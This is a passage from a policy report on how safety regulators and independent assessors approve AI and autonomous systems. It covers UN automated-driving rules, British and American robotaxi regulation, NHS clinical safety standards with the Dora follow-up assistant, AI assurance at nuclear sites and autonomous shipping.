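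The vote under the 1958 agreement created UN Regulation 185, which brings mutual recognition. Once one member country approves a vehicle's driving system, the others that apply the regulation accept that approval. The other vote created Global Technical Regulation 26, which has no mutual recognition and does not by itself change any country's law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country should start a process to bring some or all of it into its national rules. A country that decides it cannot do so must give the forum its reasons in writing.

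UN Regulation 185 is likely to enter into force in January 2027, the date given by the secretary of the UN working party that drafted it. The British government also expects early 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* instead reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month.

The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheeled vehicles. The manufacturer has to supply five main things, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft that the UN working party approved in January:

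| Requirement | What the manufacturer must provide | What the authority can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Processes for managing safety from development until after deployment, with periodic internal and external audits | Whether the processes exist and people follow them |
| Credible tests | Results from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with evidence that the simulator is accurate enough | Whether each test environment suits the claim it supports |
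| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk | Whether the evidence justifies the claims |
| In-service monitoring and reporting | Investigations and reports of safety-relevant events on the road | Whether events after approval cast doubt on the safety case |
| Data recorder | Protected records of what the driving system did, in a standard format | What happened before and during an incident |

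The examiner is the national approval authority or a testing body it designates, known as a technical service. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the examiner must verify several elements of a company's safety policy, including its principles, organisational structure, evidence of commitment and ways to involve staff in a culture of safety. A company could satisfy all of this with well-written documents, so examining the safety case and the tests matters more.

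If the authority doubts a claim, it can demand a demonstration, an audit or more tests. If it remains unconvinced, it can refuse type approval. In a country where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, the regulator has that power only if national law provides it.

Mutual recognition makes the first authority's competence very important. According to the minutes in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to countries that receive an approved vehicle. The British representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting approval. This is reasonable, since the receiving country does not repeat the assessment. But a manufacturer can choose where to apply, and an authority that misses a flaw may let the vehicle into many countries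 at once.

### Why the rules have few fixed tests

A conventional brake rule can set a speed and a maximum stopping distance. The UN rules for automated driving systems (ADS) have few such limits and include general requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules relied more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

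No practical list of tests could cover every situation a car might meet, and a manufacturer could tune its software to pass a published list. Gardner (2026) adds in *UN automated driving regulation* that no single validation method is enough for a task this complex. Flexible rules also suit manufacturers with very different designs and countries with different legal systems.

The disadvantage of safety cases is that two competent authorities could disagree about the same one, and a manufacturer cannot be sure in advance how much evidence will satisfy them. Fixed tests would still be useful as a minimum, because an authority should not need a long argument about safety to reject a car that fails to stop for a dummy on a clear, dry track.

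The drafters hope to reduce disagreements with a separate guidance and interpretation document, which explains the requirements and gives examples without adding obligations. This document was unfinished when the forum adopted the rules. In September the working party asked for a revised version to go to the forum for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). If both timetables hold, the regulation will take effect about two months before the guidance is adopted. Some countries had wanted to finish the guidance sooner, but others feared this would disrupt national consultations.

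The guidance matters most for the overall standard, which is that the system should be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Under one proposed text, manufacturers would explain how they define and apply this idea. They could compare the system with data on human drivers, assess its behaviour, or do both, and no method is presumed better. An examiner would therefore have to judge the manufacturer's choice of benchmark as well as its results.

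### What the UN rules leave unfinished

Work on a second phase began before the first took effect. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists papers from a drafting meeting in Sydney in October, several of which concern gaps in independent assessment. In one, Britain identified requirements in the regulation that had no instructions for assessing them, and assessment instructions that matched no requirement. An examiner could ignore an instruction that matches no requirement, but when a requirement has no instructions, each authority has to invent its own check.

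Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's mistake or find its cause. Japan proposed identifying the issues, then discussing possible requirements, before amending the text. Manufacturers of end-to-end systems will have to satisfy the rules in the meantime, although the drafters have not yet decided whether these systems need special treatment.

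Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) examined whether a supplier could obtain approval for a driving system separately from the car. Separate approval would avoid reassessing the same software for every model. However, the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and it could be unclear who was legally responsible for a failure. Assessors also cannot judge a driving system entirely apart from its vehicle, because stopping distance depends on the brakes and a camera's view depends on where it is mounted.

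Later in October, the Netherlands proposed that authorities regulate AI mainly through an "AI management system", which would cover a company's data, training, testing and updates. Authorities would not have to approve each updated model again, which would make frequent safety improvements easier. However, a retrained pedestrian detector could reach the road without any outsider examining it, unless authorities still required a new assessment for major changes.

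The European Commission is studying indicators that might reveal danger before a crash. Its researchers used American driving records that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Time to collision scored 0.832. The scores are promising, but the records come from human drivers, and automated cars may behave differently before a crash.

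*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), published by the FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "definitive validation" of the technology. This description is fair, since the guidance for the rules is still a draft.

### One taxi in the British system

The UK government plans to implement the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 fully from late 2027, according to its *Interacting with self-driving vehicles*. The Act should therefore be fully in operation if, for example, a company wants to run driverless taxis in London in 2028.

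The taxi first needs type approval, and approval of its driving system will involve the UN requirements. Britain would accept an approval from another country that applies UN Regulation 185. CTV News reports that vehicles from one member country can be sold in the others "without further controls", but British law also controls whether they may drive themselves.

The transport secretary is responsible for authorising the taxi and decides whether it passes the Act's "self-driving test". The test requires that the maker designed or adapted the vehicle to have a feature that lets it travel autonomously, and that the vehicle can travel safely and legally using that feature. A company, known as the authorised self-driving entity, must then ensure that the vehicle continues to pass.

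Because the taxi has no driver, its operator also needs a licence and has general responsibility for problems during the journey, such as a passenger falling ill. The operator and the self-driving entity may be different companies. If the doors will not open after a crash and a passenger is trapped, both may be involved, so they will need to agree in advance who responds.

Once the taxi is in use, the regulator will be able to demand safety data and impose sanctions. The transport secretary must also monitor the national fleet and publish a report every year. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to learn how to prevent them, rather than to establish blame. This should encourage people to speak openly, although other authorities can still prosecute or penalise a company.

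| Stage | Question | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type approval | Do the vehicle and its driving system meet technical rules? | Established for vehicles generally; UN Regulation 185 due in January 2027 |
| Authorisation | Does the vehicle pass the self-driving test? | Awaiting full implementation |
| Operator licensing | Can the company manage journeys without a driver? | Awaiting full implementation |
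| Passenger-service permit | May this company carry passengers in this area? | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| In-use regulation | Is the vehicle still safe and legal? | Awaiting full implementation |
| Incident investigation | What caused the incident, and how can others avoid it? | Awaiting full implementation |

### Driverless services before late 2027

A company can start earlier under a pilot scheme. A trial with a safety driver needs less permission, and Connick (2026), a transport department official, describes the code of practice for trials as permissive and without statutory force. Removing the safety driver requires several approvals.

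A self-driving vehicle needs either type approval or a vehicle special order, which exempts it from specific rules that it cannot meet. For the order, the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) assesses the driving system's capability, its cyber security and software updates, and how the company will manage the operation, according to the agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles*. The vehicle must also be on an official list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves, as required by a 2018 law. The VCA and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs driving tests, have adapted the driving examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles.

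The company also needs a permit to carry passengers. In *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit*, DVSA asks for a deployment safety plan, an incident management plan, financial evidence, and details of safeguarding and accessibility. A permit can last up to five years, but those for the first pilots will last about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation* (2026). Short permits let DVSA check regularly whether experience has supported the original safety plan.

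The UK government's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026) states that a service resembling a taxi needs the consent of every taxi licensing authority in its area. In London this is Transport for London (TfL), which can therefore block a service but cannot issue the permit. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) calls for the government to transfer the permit power to TfL. The committee heard about hesitant vehicles, unexpected manoeuvres and poor interactions with emergency services. It was also unconvinced that American safety results would hold on London's complex roads, a doubt that also applies to Waymo's crash record.

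London's first robotaxi service avoided the permit scheme. Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026 with a licensed private hire driver in every car. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the driver remains legally responsible even while the software is driving. At that point, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process. The Uber and Wayve cars still had drivers at the start of November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

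The service should provide useful driving data, but the data would be weak evidence about driverless operation. The driver may prevent crashes that the software would have caused, so assessors would need to study every intervention and ask what would have happened without it.

The permit regulations allow operators, emergency services and the transport secretary to share information. Khastgir (2026), in *Expert comment on the Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*, warns that without a standard format, operators will produce inconsistent evidence. For example, DVSA could not compare two companies' figures if one counted every sudden stop and the other counted only those that injured someone. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* penalises a permit holder that leads passengers to think a service has a permit when it could not lawfully run under one. That could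 matter if a company offers both driverless and supervised taxis through the same app.

The transport minister Simon Lightwood promised that safety would be "independently assessed, monitored and enforced" (Lightwood (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*), but did not name the assessor. The VCA and DVSA are independent of the companies, which is the most important kind of independence here. But both belong to the transport department, which also wants the industry to grow. In the same statement, Lightwood described the permits as "unlocking growth". Publishing the reasons for each decision would help outsiders judge whether safety had come first.

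### The standard of a careful and competent driver

The transport secretary will apply the self-driving test with "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft of the statement. The consultation on it ran from June to 9 September, so the final principles may differ.

The draft has ten principles. Self-driving vehicles should:

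1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within their design limits
10. suit the territory where they operate

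Part of the sixth principle is to avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, a concern that the 2022 report on responsible innovation had raised. The tenth requires any comparison with human drivers to use data from comparable places and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so crash rates from Phoenix would not be enough on their own.

The Act requires ministers to aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers, and the draft sets no higher standard. The Law Commissions' 2022 review had consulted on this standard and two others: as safe as a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer overall than the average human driver.

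If average drivers had four injury crashes per million miles and careful, competent drivers had two (both figures are invented), a fleet with three would be safer than average but less safe than careful, competent drivers. The no-fault standard depends on who caused each crash, so the crash rate alone would not show whether the fleet met it. That standard is also very strict, because even careful people sometimes make mistakes that cause crashes. Respondents to the consultation agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but not on how much safer. The Law Commissions therefore recommended that ministers choose the standard.

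The previous government then proposed "competent and careful" as the standard, which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed. The transport department later held six public workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the standard and were more accepting once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They also found the phrase ambiguous and tended to define it by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards. Some suggested using the advanced driving exam as the benchmark, and other participants liked the idea.

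#### The case for a higher standard

Supporters of a higher standard say that careful and competent driving is a modest goal for software that never gets tired or drunk. They also think a higher standard would make people more willing to accept the vehicles, and research by DG Cities, cited in the consultation, found that it could significantly increase public support.

The government objects that nobody has defined a higher standard or shown how to measure it. It also wants to match the UN rules, because additional British requirements could delay vehicles that would make roads safer. Industry respondents agreed. One respondent suggested that very cautious vehicles might provoke drivers behind them to drive aggressively.

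The objection about definitions is weak, because the government's call for evidence did not produce a clear definition of "careful and competent" either. An advanced driving test would at least be specific. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering another specific standard for automated lane-keeping systems, based on drivers skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

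A better argument for requiring self-driving vehicles only to match a careful human driver is that a higher standard would delay their approval. If vehicles that drive this well are ready, keeping them off the road would leave more journeys to people who are tired, drunk or distracted. But this argument depends on the authority being able to tell whether vehicles have reached that level. Testing them rigorously against the lower standard may protect people better than a vague assessment against a higher one.

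#### Behaviour or crash rates

The weakest step in the government's reasoning is its assumption that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be equally safe and road safety will improve. A driving examiner can assess a person in less than an hour because the examiner already knows a great deal about people. Someone who drives well would also know not to move the car while a pedestrian is underneath it. Cruise's taxi could drive through a city and still make that mistake. Examiners of automated vehicles therefore need to search deliberately for unfamiliar failures, not just give a longer driving test.

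The draft sets no numerical limit on crashes. The government argues that early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, that local crash data are unreliable, and that nobody will have the figures at the time of authorisation.

A pilot of 15 self-driving cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need about 500 years to cover the 275 million miles without a death that would show a death rate below the American average. Injury crashes are more common. Human drivers have nearly four per million miles in Waymo's comparison, so the same cars would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show a lower rate. They could drive that in roughly a year and a half, about the length of the longest initial permits.

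British roads are different, and a single crash would increase the required mileage. The result would also only show that the cars were safer than average drivers, because nobody has a reliable crash rate for careful and competent drivers. Even so, the government could set a numerical warning level for injury crashes and use it when deciding whether to renew a permit.

### The United States

The United States helped negotiate the UN rules and voted for the version under the 1998 agreement, but Sidley thinks the country "almost certainly will not" copy them into law. American safety standards must be specific and objective, which is easier to achieve for braking distances than for safety cases. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, and no federal standard covers how well an automated system drives. A developer can therefore sell a conventional car with new driving software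 without any federal official examining the software first, although state law may limit where the car can drive.

NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, has focused on voluntary guidance and on removing rules that obstruct new designs. It has studied how 81 federal standards apply to automated and other unconventional vehicles (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*). In January 2026 it asked which standards no longer served a meaningful safety purpose (Covington, *Federal vehicle safety at midyear*, 2026). Removing a rule that assumes a human driver may be sensible, but it does not create a test for the software that replaces the driver.

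On 31 July 2026, NHTSA began to update its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The public can comment until the end of July 2027. The proposed chapters cover safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, among other subjects. These subjects are similar to those in the UN requirements, but a company could ignore the finished guidance without breaking federal law. NHTSA went further in an earlier proposal, AV STEP, under which applicants would supply an independent assessment of their safety case.

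Crash reporting is compulsory, and federal authorities penalised Cruise for omitting from its reports that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA has asked for approval to continue compulsory reporting for three more years with fewer requirements, which it says will focus the reports on safety-critical information. This could save time for the regulator and the companies. But reports of minor collisions can reveal a fault before it injures somebody, so the regulator should be careful about which reports it stops requiring.

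US Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. According to Sidley, the bill would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and is intended to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. A single framework would make it easier to operate automated vehicles across the country, but it could weaken protection in states whose current rules are stricter than the new federal ones.

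Since April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required a safety case covering 14 subjects, but manufacturers can choose their own methods and standards. The DMV decides whether to grant a permit and can suspend one, as it did with Cruise in 2023. This makes its role closer to that of a European approval authority than to NHTSA's. However, California controls operation only on its own roads, whereas European type approval applies to a vehicle model wherever its owner takes it.

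### Where independent assessment is compulsory

All these systems give somebody outside the developer some role, but the strength of that role varies:

| System | Independent assessment before use | Possible role for a university |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Compulsory, by the approval authority or its technical service | Examiner only if an authority designates it as a technical service |
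| Britain's pilot scheme | Compulsory, by government agencies | Adviser or supplier of evidence |
| Britain's full scheme | Compulsory, through type approval and authorisation | Not settled; the authorisation process awaits consultation |
| US federal law | Absent for driving software | Voluntary reviewer for a manufacturer |
| AV STEP proposal | Compulsory for applicants | Possible assessor if it met the programme's conditions |
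| California | The DMV reviews the safety case; outside technical review is optional | Possible reviewer under contract to the DMV |

The UN separately requires external audits of the safety management system. A university might have the skills to audit a company, but it would need staff who can do this regularly and to a consistent standard, and most academic centres do research and teaching instead. A commercial testing organisation may be better at routine inspections, while a university may be more useful for unusual questions, such as whether simulated fog affects a detector the same way as real fog.

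In European type approval, manufacturers normally pay the technical service for its work, so it has the same conflict of interest as other paid assessors. A university with a research contract from the manufacturer would have this conflict too.

For difficult parts of an authorisation, Britain could divide the work as Singapore did with CETRAN, where a university ran tests and the transport authority made the decision. The VCA could commission a university to examine a simulator or repeat some tests, then publish a summary of the findings with its own decision. The VCA would need enough expertise to ask the right questions and to reject the university's findings if the evidence did not support them.

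## Healthcare, nuclear sites and shipping

A government agency has to give its consent before a driverless taxi can carry passengers in Britain. An English hospital can start using some kinds of AI even if nobody outside the hospital and its supplier has examined the safety argument. In the nuclear industry, a regulator can stop operators. Shipowners deal mostly with private companies that inspect ships on behalf of governments.

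### Two safety cases for hospital software

In England, the manufacturer of a health computer system and the organisation that uses it must each argue that it is safe. The DCB0129 standard applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to hospitals, GP practices and care providers. Both have their legal basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The manufacturer must manage clinical risks throughout development, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The hospital must then assess the risks of using the system on its own wards. Each writes a hazard log and a safety case, and its clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, approves them.

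When a hospital buys software that telephones patients after surgery, the manufacturer can measure how often the software misunderstands phrases such as "my eye is throbbing", but only the hospital knows whether a nurse will ring the patient back the same day. If the manufacturer bases its safety case on a call within 24 hours and nobody at the hospital reads that assumption, the manufacturer's and the hospital's safety cases could both look sound even though the patient waits a week.

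Neither standard requires an outside assessor. The clinical safety officer works for the organisation that wrote the safety case, so this is first-party assessment. The hospital can demand the manufacturer's documents and refuse to buy, which is a useful second-party check if someone at the hospital can understand them. Many hospitals may not have followed the standards at all. In January 2025, Mediformatica, a health news aggregator, carried a report that clinical safety officers had warned that hospitals' past failure to comply put patients at risk.

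The current versions of both standards date from 2018, before large language models were a concern for hospitals. The health minister Gillian Merron confirmed a review in September 2024, according to Digital Health News' *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*. NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, then ran a consultation that closed on 11 September 2026. It wants the revised standards to cover AI that supports clinical decisions and systems that share data across organisations. The 2018 versions remain mandatory while it considers the replies.

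### The medicines regulator and voluntary guidance

Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can be a medical device, in which case the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates it. An approved body, usually a private company designated by the MHRA, must assess devices in the higher risk classes before they are sold. For most devices in class I, the lowest class, the manufacturer declares that the product complies with the regulations and registers it. The MHRA can investigate later and order a dangerous product off the market.

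In 2024 the MHRA opened the AI Airlock, a sandbox in which it works with companies on problems that existing rules do not settle. Philips, an early participant, brought software that drafts the summary of a radiology report. The problem was how to catch fabricated statements in the draft. Lenus brought a tool that predicts which patients with chronic lung disease will get worse, and had to work out how to explain a prediction to the clinician who must act on it. Newton's Tree brought a service that detects when a model's performance declines after sale. The Airlock helps the regulator learn, but products that go through it still need the usual certification. Its few participants also volunteered, so the regulator can learn little from them about companies that would rather avoid close scrutiny.

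The British Standards Institution published BS 30440 in 2023. The standard sets out, in a form that an auditor can check, what the supplier of a healthcare AI product should be able to show at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring in use. Mark Sujan, who became York's professor of safety science the following year, helped to write it. The standard is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether hospitals make compliance a condition of purchase.

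York also belongs to CERSI-AI, a centre of excellence for regulatory science in AI and digital health led from the University of Birmingham. CERSI-AI will help regulators balance innovation with safe deployment, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2025 news* (2025). Alastair Denniston, the Birmingham professor who leads it, also chairs the national commission that the MHRA set up in September 2025 to advise on rules for healthcare AI. This gives academics direct access to the people writing the rules, but it won't be clear whether academics have changed any of them until the new rules appear.

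### Dora, a telephone call after eye surgery

Dora, an automated voice system made by the British company Ufonia, telephones patients three to four weeks after routine cataract surgery. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* describes the version that NHS hospitals use. A rule-based program asks about redness, pain, vision problems, flashing lights and floaters. A fixed algorithm turns the answers into a "Pass" or a "Fail", and a clinician reviews the recommendation. Dora is a class I device, so the law did not require an approved body to examine it first.

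The main evidence comes from *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant*, by Meinert and colleagues, who recruited 225 patients at two British teaching hospitals between September 2021 and January 2022. An eye specialist listened to each patient's call with the assistant, Dora, and decided independently whether the patient needed further review. Dora flagged 94% of the patients the specialist would have reviewed (its sensitivity) and cleared 86% of the others (its specificity).

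Dora cleared four patients whom the specialist would have kept under review. When the team rang them back, none needed further care. But four misses at a sensitivity of 94% imply that the specialist would have kept only about 67 patients under review, so the true sensitivity could plausibly lie between about 85% and 98%. The specialist was also an imperfect standard. Of the 117 patients Dora cleared, 11 later needed an unexpected change in their care, and the specialist had also cleared all 11, so some problems may not be detectable over the telephone.

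Two of the researchers worked for Ufonia at the time, and one of them was a director and shareholder. Public research money paid for the study, and the specialist, not the company, made the deciding judgement on each patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a review of the field, rates this as the strongest clinical evidence on AI follow-up after cataract surgery, but not as enough to justify replacing ordinary visits everywhere. A Dutch version called patients after only one week. It correctly found no clinical concerns in 36 patients (41.4%), according to *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, so these patients could have avoided a call from a clinician.

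The published argument for Dora's safety depends more on the limits around the AI than on the AI itself. Ufonia chose patients whose surgery had been uncomplicated, restricted the questions to known warning signs, kept machine learning out of the final decision and left a clinician in charge. These are good choices, and they make the safety case short enough for a hospital's safety officer to check. The clinician's review is the limit most likely to weaken over time, because someone who has read 500 correct "Pass" reports will probably read the next one quickly.

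The safety argument is harder to make for Ufonia's next version. In July 2025 Moorfields Eye Hospital's *AI Trial Expands Patient Access with Multilingual Clinical Consultations* (2025) announced a trial in several languages, with York's centre among the partners. A large language model will hold the conversation, answer patients' questions and summarise what they said, while the fixed algorithm still decides between "Pass" and "Fail". The algorithm's decision depends on the accuracy of that summary. If a patient describes "a curtain" across one eye, a possible sign of a detached retina, and the model records blurred vision, the algorithm will assess the wrong symptom. The algorithm also cannot correct a bad answer to a patient's question. The trial's safety case therefore needs separate evidence on the summaries and the answers, in every language.

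A York computer scientist was an author of the British trial of Dora, and Kaas and colleagues used Dora to try out York's ethics argument. Hospitals now use Dora, but no English rule appears to have changed because of this work.

### Nuclear sites and goal-setting

Like the offshore rules that followed Piper Alpha, British nuclear law sets goals, and the operator must show in its safety case that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses the case. For changes with serious potential consequences, ONR can withhold its agreement until it is satisfied with the case.

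ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on a seven-month project that tried this approach on AI, paid for by a government fund for regulators. Four operators, including Sellafield and the company building Hinkley Point C, supplied two uses for AI. One was software that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds, and the other would separate intermediate-level radioactive waste from low-level waste. In workshops, regulators and operators drafted parts of a mock safety case under three claims, which were that the requirements are adequate, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them.

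Nuclear manufacturers make few bad welds, so there are few pictures of defects for training the weld software. The same scarcity affects testing. To show with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 1% of defects, testers would need about 300 defective welds, and the software would have to detect every one. A developer could use welds from other industries or synthetic pictures, but would then have to argue that they resemble nuclear welds.

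York's centre was a partner in the project. Participants studied the centre's AMLAS method for machine-learning components as an example from outside the nuclear industry. The Health and Safety Executive and the testing company TÜV SÜD also took part.

ONR found "no fundamental reasons" why the two proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. The finding is modest because nobody submitted a complete case, and ONR states that the report is not a formal regulatory position. A separate team will assess any real application, which is important because the project aimed to speed up the use of AI and its staff may have grown attached to the proposals they helped to improve.

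### Adelard's framework for AI in nuclear plants

ONR also commissioned two reports from Adelard, the safety consultancy that Robin Bloomfield of City St George's co-founded. Adelard now belongs to the security company NCC Group. Bloomfield was the lead author of Adelard's earlier review for ONR in 2021.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) classifies uses of AI by how much they can do without a person. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) attaches a relative level of risk to each:

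| Level | What the AI does | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Retrieves or presents facts | Low |
| Advice | Suggests an action, which a person must accept | Low |
| Limited control | Acts within a narrow range, such as adjusting one valve, while a person can intervene | Medium |
| Full autonomy | Plans sequences of actions across several systems | High |

A further table in the route map rates risk by how badly a failure would affect the plant's safety functions and how easily anyone would notice it. The two tables can give different ratings. The weld software is low risk by autonomy because it only gives advice. But if it passes a cracked weld, the picture looks like any other good one, and the mistake may go unnoticed for years. The software is therefore high risk under the further table when the weld matters greatly to safety. Adelard acknowledges that misleading advice can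 be dangerous, and an assessor would do well to use the higher of the two risk ratings. Neither table includes how often the AI fails, because Adelard thinks this may be too hard to estimate.

The report's most important conclusion explains that omission. Adelard considers it infeasible at present for an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest uses. The British nuclear industry normally justifies safety software by showing that engineers followed excellent practice and by having independent people test the result. Both methods are weaker for machine learning, because engineers have little settled good practice to follow, and a tester who finds correct answers for two similar inputs cannot assume that the answers for inputs between them are correct.

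Adelard's solution is to argue mainly about the system around the AI. It offers the operator three possible claims:

- **The plant can tolerate any mistake.** The AI might adjust a flow rate, for example, within a range where every setting is safe.
- **Something else will catch the mistake.** A conventional device or a person detects the failure in time and brings the plant to a safe state.
- **The AI removes more risk than it adds.** A robot might sometimes drop a container but keep workers away from radiation.

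The first claim is the easiest to defend, but it does not show that the AI is worth having. As Adelard points out, a random number generator would also be safe if every possible output were safe. The operator must still show that the AI does the job better than ordinary equipment.

Relying on something else to catch the AI's mistakes requires a monitor, which can check the AI's inputs, internal state or outputs. Monitors usually enforce limits rather than try to recognise every wrong answer, because if simple software could do that, the plant would hardly need the AI. Human oversight is also only a partial solution. An operator who has to spot errors in a system that nobody can fully explain may become a "liability sink", the person who takes the blame.

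Adelard also advises against relying on an AI's own confidence score during operation, because there is little evidence that these scores match the AI's actual chance of being right. York's DeepDECS method uses a confidence check, but only after measuring on test data how well the check separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. The two positions are compatible if the operator repeats that measurement whenever conditions change. Adelard's advice is a sensible default for operators who have not made these measurements.

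Uncertainty causes the most trouble for the claim about removing more risk than the AI adds, because the operator has to compare a well-understood risk with a poorly understood one. If workers already receive a known radiation dose, the benefit of a robot is easy to calculate, but the chance that it will puncture a container is hard to estimate. Adelard leaves this comparison to existing guidance on risk and lists managing change, monitoring and the limits of testing among 11 subjects for more research. Adelard is a consultancy that sells research, so it has some interest in finding that more is needed, but the gaps it lists are real.

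The route map places the British nuclear industry early in the first of three phases. In the second phase, with a timescale of one to five years, the regulator would update its assessment principles and accept the first AI for uses with low safety demands. So far the academic and consultancy work has given ONR's staff a vocabulary and some practice, but the rules are unchanged.

### York's robotic arm

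Old nuclear sites contain many gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets where workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. York's centre has studied whether a robot arm trained by reinforcement learning could clear them out. The Robotics and AI Collaboration (RAICo), whose members include Sellafield and the UK Atomic Energy Authority, paid for the project.

The team built a mock glovebox in York with an industrial arm, a two-fingered gripper and two 3D cameras. The set-up included 3D-printed imitations of fuel pellets and a makeshift "glass wall" that could interfere with the cameras' view (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025, *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning*). The arm trained in a simulator that copied this set-up. The team analysed how the arm's functions could fail and derived safety requirements, such as putting each object in the right place and not damaging the glovebox.

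The team demonstrated the arm to regulators and industry in January 2025. The demonstration showed that an arm could learn simple tasks such as identifying, picking up and moving objects, and that established hazard analysis can produce requirements for a learned controller. It did not show that the arm met those requirements in a real glovebox. York used no radioactive material, and neither of its accounts includes a failure rate or a finished safety case. As of June 2025, the team had yet to apply AMLAS more fully to the arm. In July 2025, Imrie and colleagues published the reinforcement-learning version of AMLAS, which they demonstrated on a simulated delivery vehicle. They left trials on a physical robot to future work.

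The project's hazard analysis also assumes that somebody has already disentangled the objects, which needs attention before anyone uses the arm at Sellafield. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *RrOBO* describes gloveboxes, some 60 years old, that still hold contaminated pipework, cables and sharp objects. Untangling these items may be the hardest part of the work. In the RrOBO project, specialists fitted a robotic arm to an active glovebox at Sellafield and operated it. That is an important practical step, but it is not evidence about York's learned controller.

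York's SACE method for whole systems has had a trial closer to industry. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) reviews the experience of applying it to a robotic glovebox under development at the UK Atomic Energy Authority. Two York researchers co-wrote the paper, but the engineers building the robot led it.

### Autonomous ships and the international code

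The main rules for ships come from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency whose existing safety treaty assumes that ships have a crew. The IMO has been writing a code for autonomous ships, and its safety committee set a timetable for it in 2025. A voluntary code for cargo ships is due for adoption in May 2026, and governments would then collect experience with it. A compulsory code would follow by July 2030 and take effect in January 2032, as the first treaty rules written specifically for autonomous ships.

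The country where a ship is registered, its flag state, decides whether the ship may sail. The treaty lets a flag state accept an unusual design if it is at least as safe as a conventional one, and the ship's designer or owner has to argue that it is. Countries differ in how closely they check this, and an owner can choose where to register.

A safety case is harder to make when work is divided between ship and shore. In an example with invented figures, a ship steers itself at 12 knots while an operator in a control centre watches several ships. The ship meets a situation it cannot handle and alerts the operator. If the alarm and video take 30 seconds to arrive and the operator needs another minute to understand the scene, the ship travels about 550 metres. In open sea that may be harmless, but in a harbour it could be the whole width of the channel. The safety case has to specify who is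 in control during those 90 seconds and what the ship does if the connection fails.

York has approached such questions through studies of how seafarers work and through the projects it funded. In harbours, a pilot with local knowledge usually comes aboard to guide the ship. In February 2026 Kate Preston of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy argued that engineers need to understand the complexity of this work before they add autonomy to it. While giving steering advice, a pilot may also be talking to tug crews, watching small boats and judging how much the captain has understood. A developer who replaced only the steering advice might not notice that someone else would have to do these other tasks.

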